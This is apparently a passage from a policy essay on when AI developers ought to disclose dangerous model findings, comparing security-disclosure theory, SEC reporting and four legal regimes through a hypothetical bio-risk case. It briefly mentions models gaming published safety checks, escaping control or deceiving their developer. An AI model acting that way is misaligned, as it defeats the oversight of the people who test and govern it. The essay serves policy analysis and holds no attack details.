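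In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) judges when each view is likely to be right by comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Disclosing a guard's patrol schedule mainly helps attackers, but disclosing a flaw in widely used software may help defenders more, because there are many of them and no private way to reach them all. Swire also considers whether attackers can easily try again. Secrets about a popular program's defenses don't last, because a hacker can attack it thousands of times and learn from each failure, while someone raiding a guarded building rarely gets a second try.

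The value of secrecy about an AI system depends on whether outsiders can probe it. Anyone can send a public chatbot thousands of prompts, so hiding how its filters work delays attackers only briefly. Secrecy is more useful for an unreleased model or the security protecting its weights, which outsiders can't probe.

Hall and colleagues identify further limits to the comparison with computer security. When someone finds a software flaw, it is usually clear whom to warn. If a model reveals private information from its training data, the people affected may include the developer, the owner of the data and everyone described in it, and their interests may conflict. Publishing the measures that a developer uses to train or check a model can also make them easier to game, a problem for which Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security.

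Even computer security researchers who oppose obscurity normally tell the owner about a flaw first and the public after a delay for repairs, which is close to the SEC's approach to cyberattacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can publish general details about risks without harming security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) would make a system's design, test methods and general hazards public, but share the prompts and recipes for defeating safeguards only with trusted people. This distinction is sensible and easy to apply in clear cases, but it doesn't settle who should decide the unclear ones, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

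### Why disclosure rules take years to work

Even without security restrictions, publishing information does not quickly make a product safer. Mary Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas*, written after seven AI companies promised the White House greater transparency in July 2023, says that effective disclosure rules can take years or decades to develop. They begin as political compromises, and companies may shape them to suit their own interests. The information may be hard to use, customers may have no safer product to switch to, and companies may not respond even when customers leave.

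Her main example is corporate financial reporting. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require standardized reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt, called the disclosure requirement "a modest first installment". Investors found the reports useful and supported more of them. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on the system, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises.

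On this account, a disclosure rule succeeds if the information becomes broader, more accurate and more widely used over time. The restrictions on hazard data interrupted that process. The EPA has twice taken chemical plants' plans offline within about two years of posting them, so few readers had time to build tools or habits around them. The Toxics Release Inventory stayed public, and newspapers and environmental groups learned to use it.

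Graham's account is a reason not to dismiss California's law just because its first documents are vague. But investors in the 1930s could wait for better reports. AI models change within months, so a rule that takes 20 years to mature may come too late for the risks that prompted it. The reports in her example also had a strong group of readers with money at stake. Most AI developers' safety documents have no such group, although insurers, large customers and investors might form one.

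*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes making existing investors the audience for AI disclosures. Public companies would report material AI incidents within four business days, as they do cyberattacks. The paper found that about two-thirds of more than 7,800 company filings on AI were overwhelmingly positive, so investors currently hear little bad news. It acknowledges that the proposal would miss privately owned developers unless Congress also made it harder for large firms to stay private.

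### One biological risk under four sets of rules

Suppose an invented developer, Larkhill, is testing an unreleased model. On March 1, 2027, it finds that the model gives people without specialist training real help with a biological weapon. Larkhill writes a report containing a general summary, a description of the tests, the prompts and answers, and the safeguards it will add. It plans to release the model with those safeguards on May 3.

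Only SB 53 would apply to Larkhill. The other cases are hypothetical. In them, lawmakers have copied the rules for chemical plants, energy infrastructure or cyberattacks, and Larkhill files any report those rules require on the day of the discovery.

| Rules | The public | Vetted researchers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | The full report, on paper and in person, once a copy is available. Online, only the test conditions | The full report, which they may not pass on | The full report, on request |
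| CEII | A redacted version, soon after March 1 | A full copy under a non-disclosure agreement, on March 22 at the earliest | The full report, on March 1 |
| SEC delay | A general announcement by March 5, or as late as July 3 if the Attorney General allows every delay | The same as the public | The FBI and Justice Department learn more if Larkhill asks for a delay |
| SB 53 | A summary on May 3, with any redactions | Whatever Larkhill chooses to show them | The same as the public, unless Larkhill covers it in a report on internal use |

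The reading room would be the most dangerous choice. It suited chemical data because each estimate revealed little about how to cause a release, and the monthly limit kept people from collecting thousands of them. A single page of prompts and answers from Larkhill's report might be enough to do harm, and a visitor could copy it by hand, so a limit of 10 reports a month would not prevent this.

The CEII rules would separate the summary from the dangerous details and let independent experts check Larkhill's conclusions, but they would be slow. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) gives the company at least five business days to comment on a request and at least five more days' notice before release. A biologist who applied on March 8 could see the report on March 22 if officials decided immediately, but some groups have waited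 four to six months for FERC's data. With a wait that long, the biologist would see the report only after the model went on sale in May.

The five-year label would also suit parts of the report badly. Details of how this model's filters worked would probably be useless by March 2032, but a biological method does not go out of date with the model, and officials might need to protect it for much longer.

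Under the SEC's approach, the Justice Department would ask whether the announcement itself was dangerous. Nobody outside Larkhill could use the model in March, so a general statement that it had failed a biological safety test would probably do little harm, and the department would have little reason to approve a delay. If the model were already public, criminals could learn from the same statement which model to try, and a delay while Larkhill repaired the safeguards would make sense. But Larkhill would have to announce the finding only if investors would consider it important. Strauss and colleagues deliberately base their proposal on effects on a business and its customers rather than on what a model can do, so a dangerous test result with no financial effect might not count.

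SB 53 would not require anyone to act in March, because the finding is not a critical safety incident. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not escaped control or deceived its developer. Larkhill would summarize its assessment when it released the model, and could redact the prompts and much else. If it canceled the release, the public might never learn of the result. The state would learn of it only if Larkhill considered its own use of the model a catastrophic risk and included the result in a periodic summary. The federal tests would not cover the finding, since the 2026 order is about cyber capabilities.

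Ortega's proposal would give regulators, but not the public, earlier notice in one situation. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would have to write down its reasons for believing that the model did not threaten national security. It would then have 24 hours to tell a government agency about anything that weakened those reasons. If Larkhill had already released the model on the ground that it gave no useful help with biological weapons, it would have to report the finding to the agency by March 2, before anyone was hurt.
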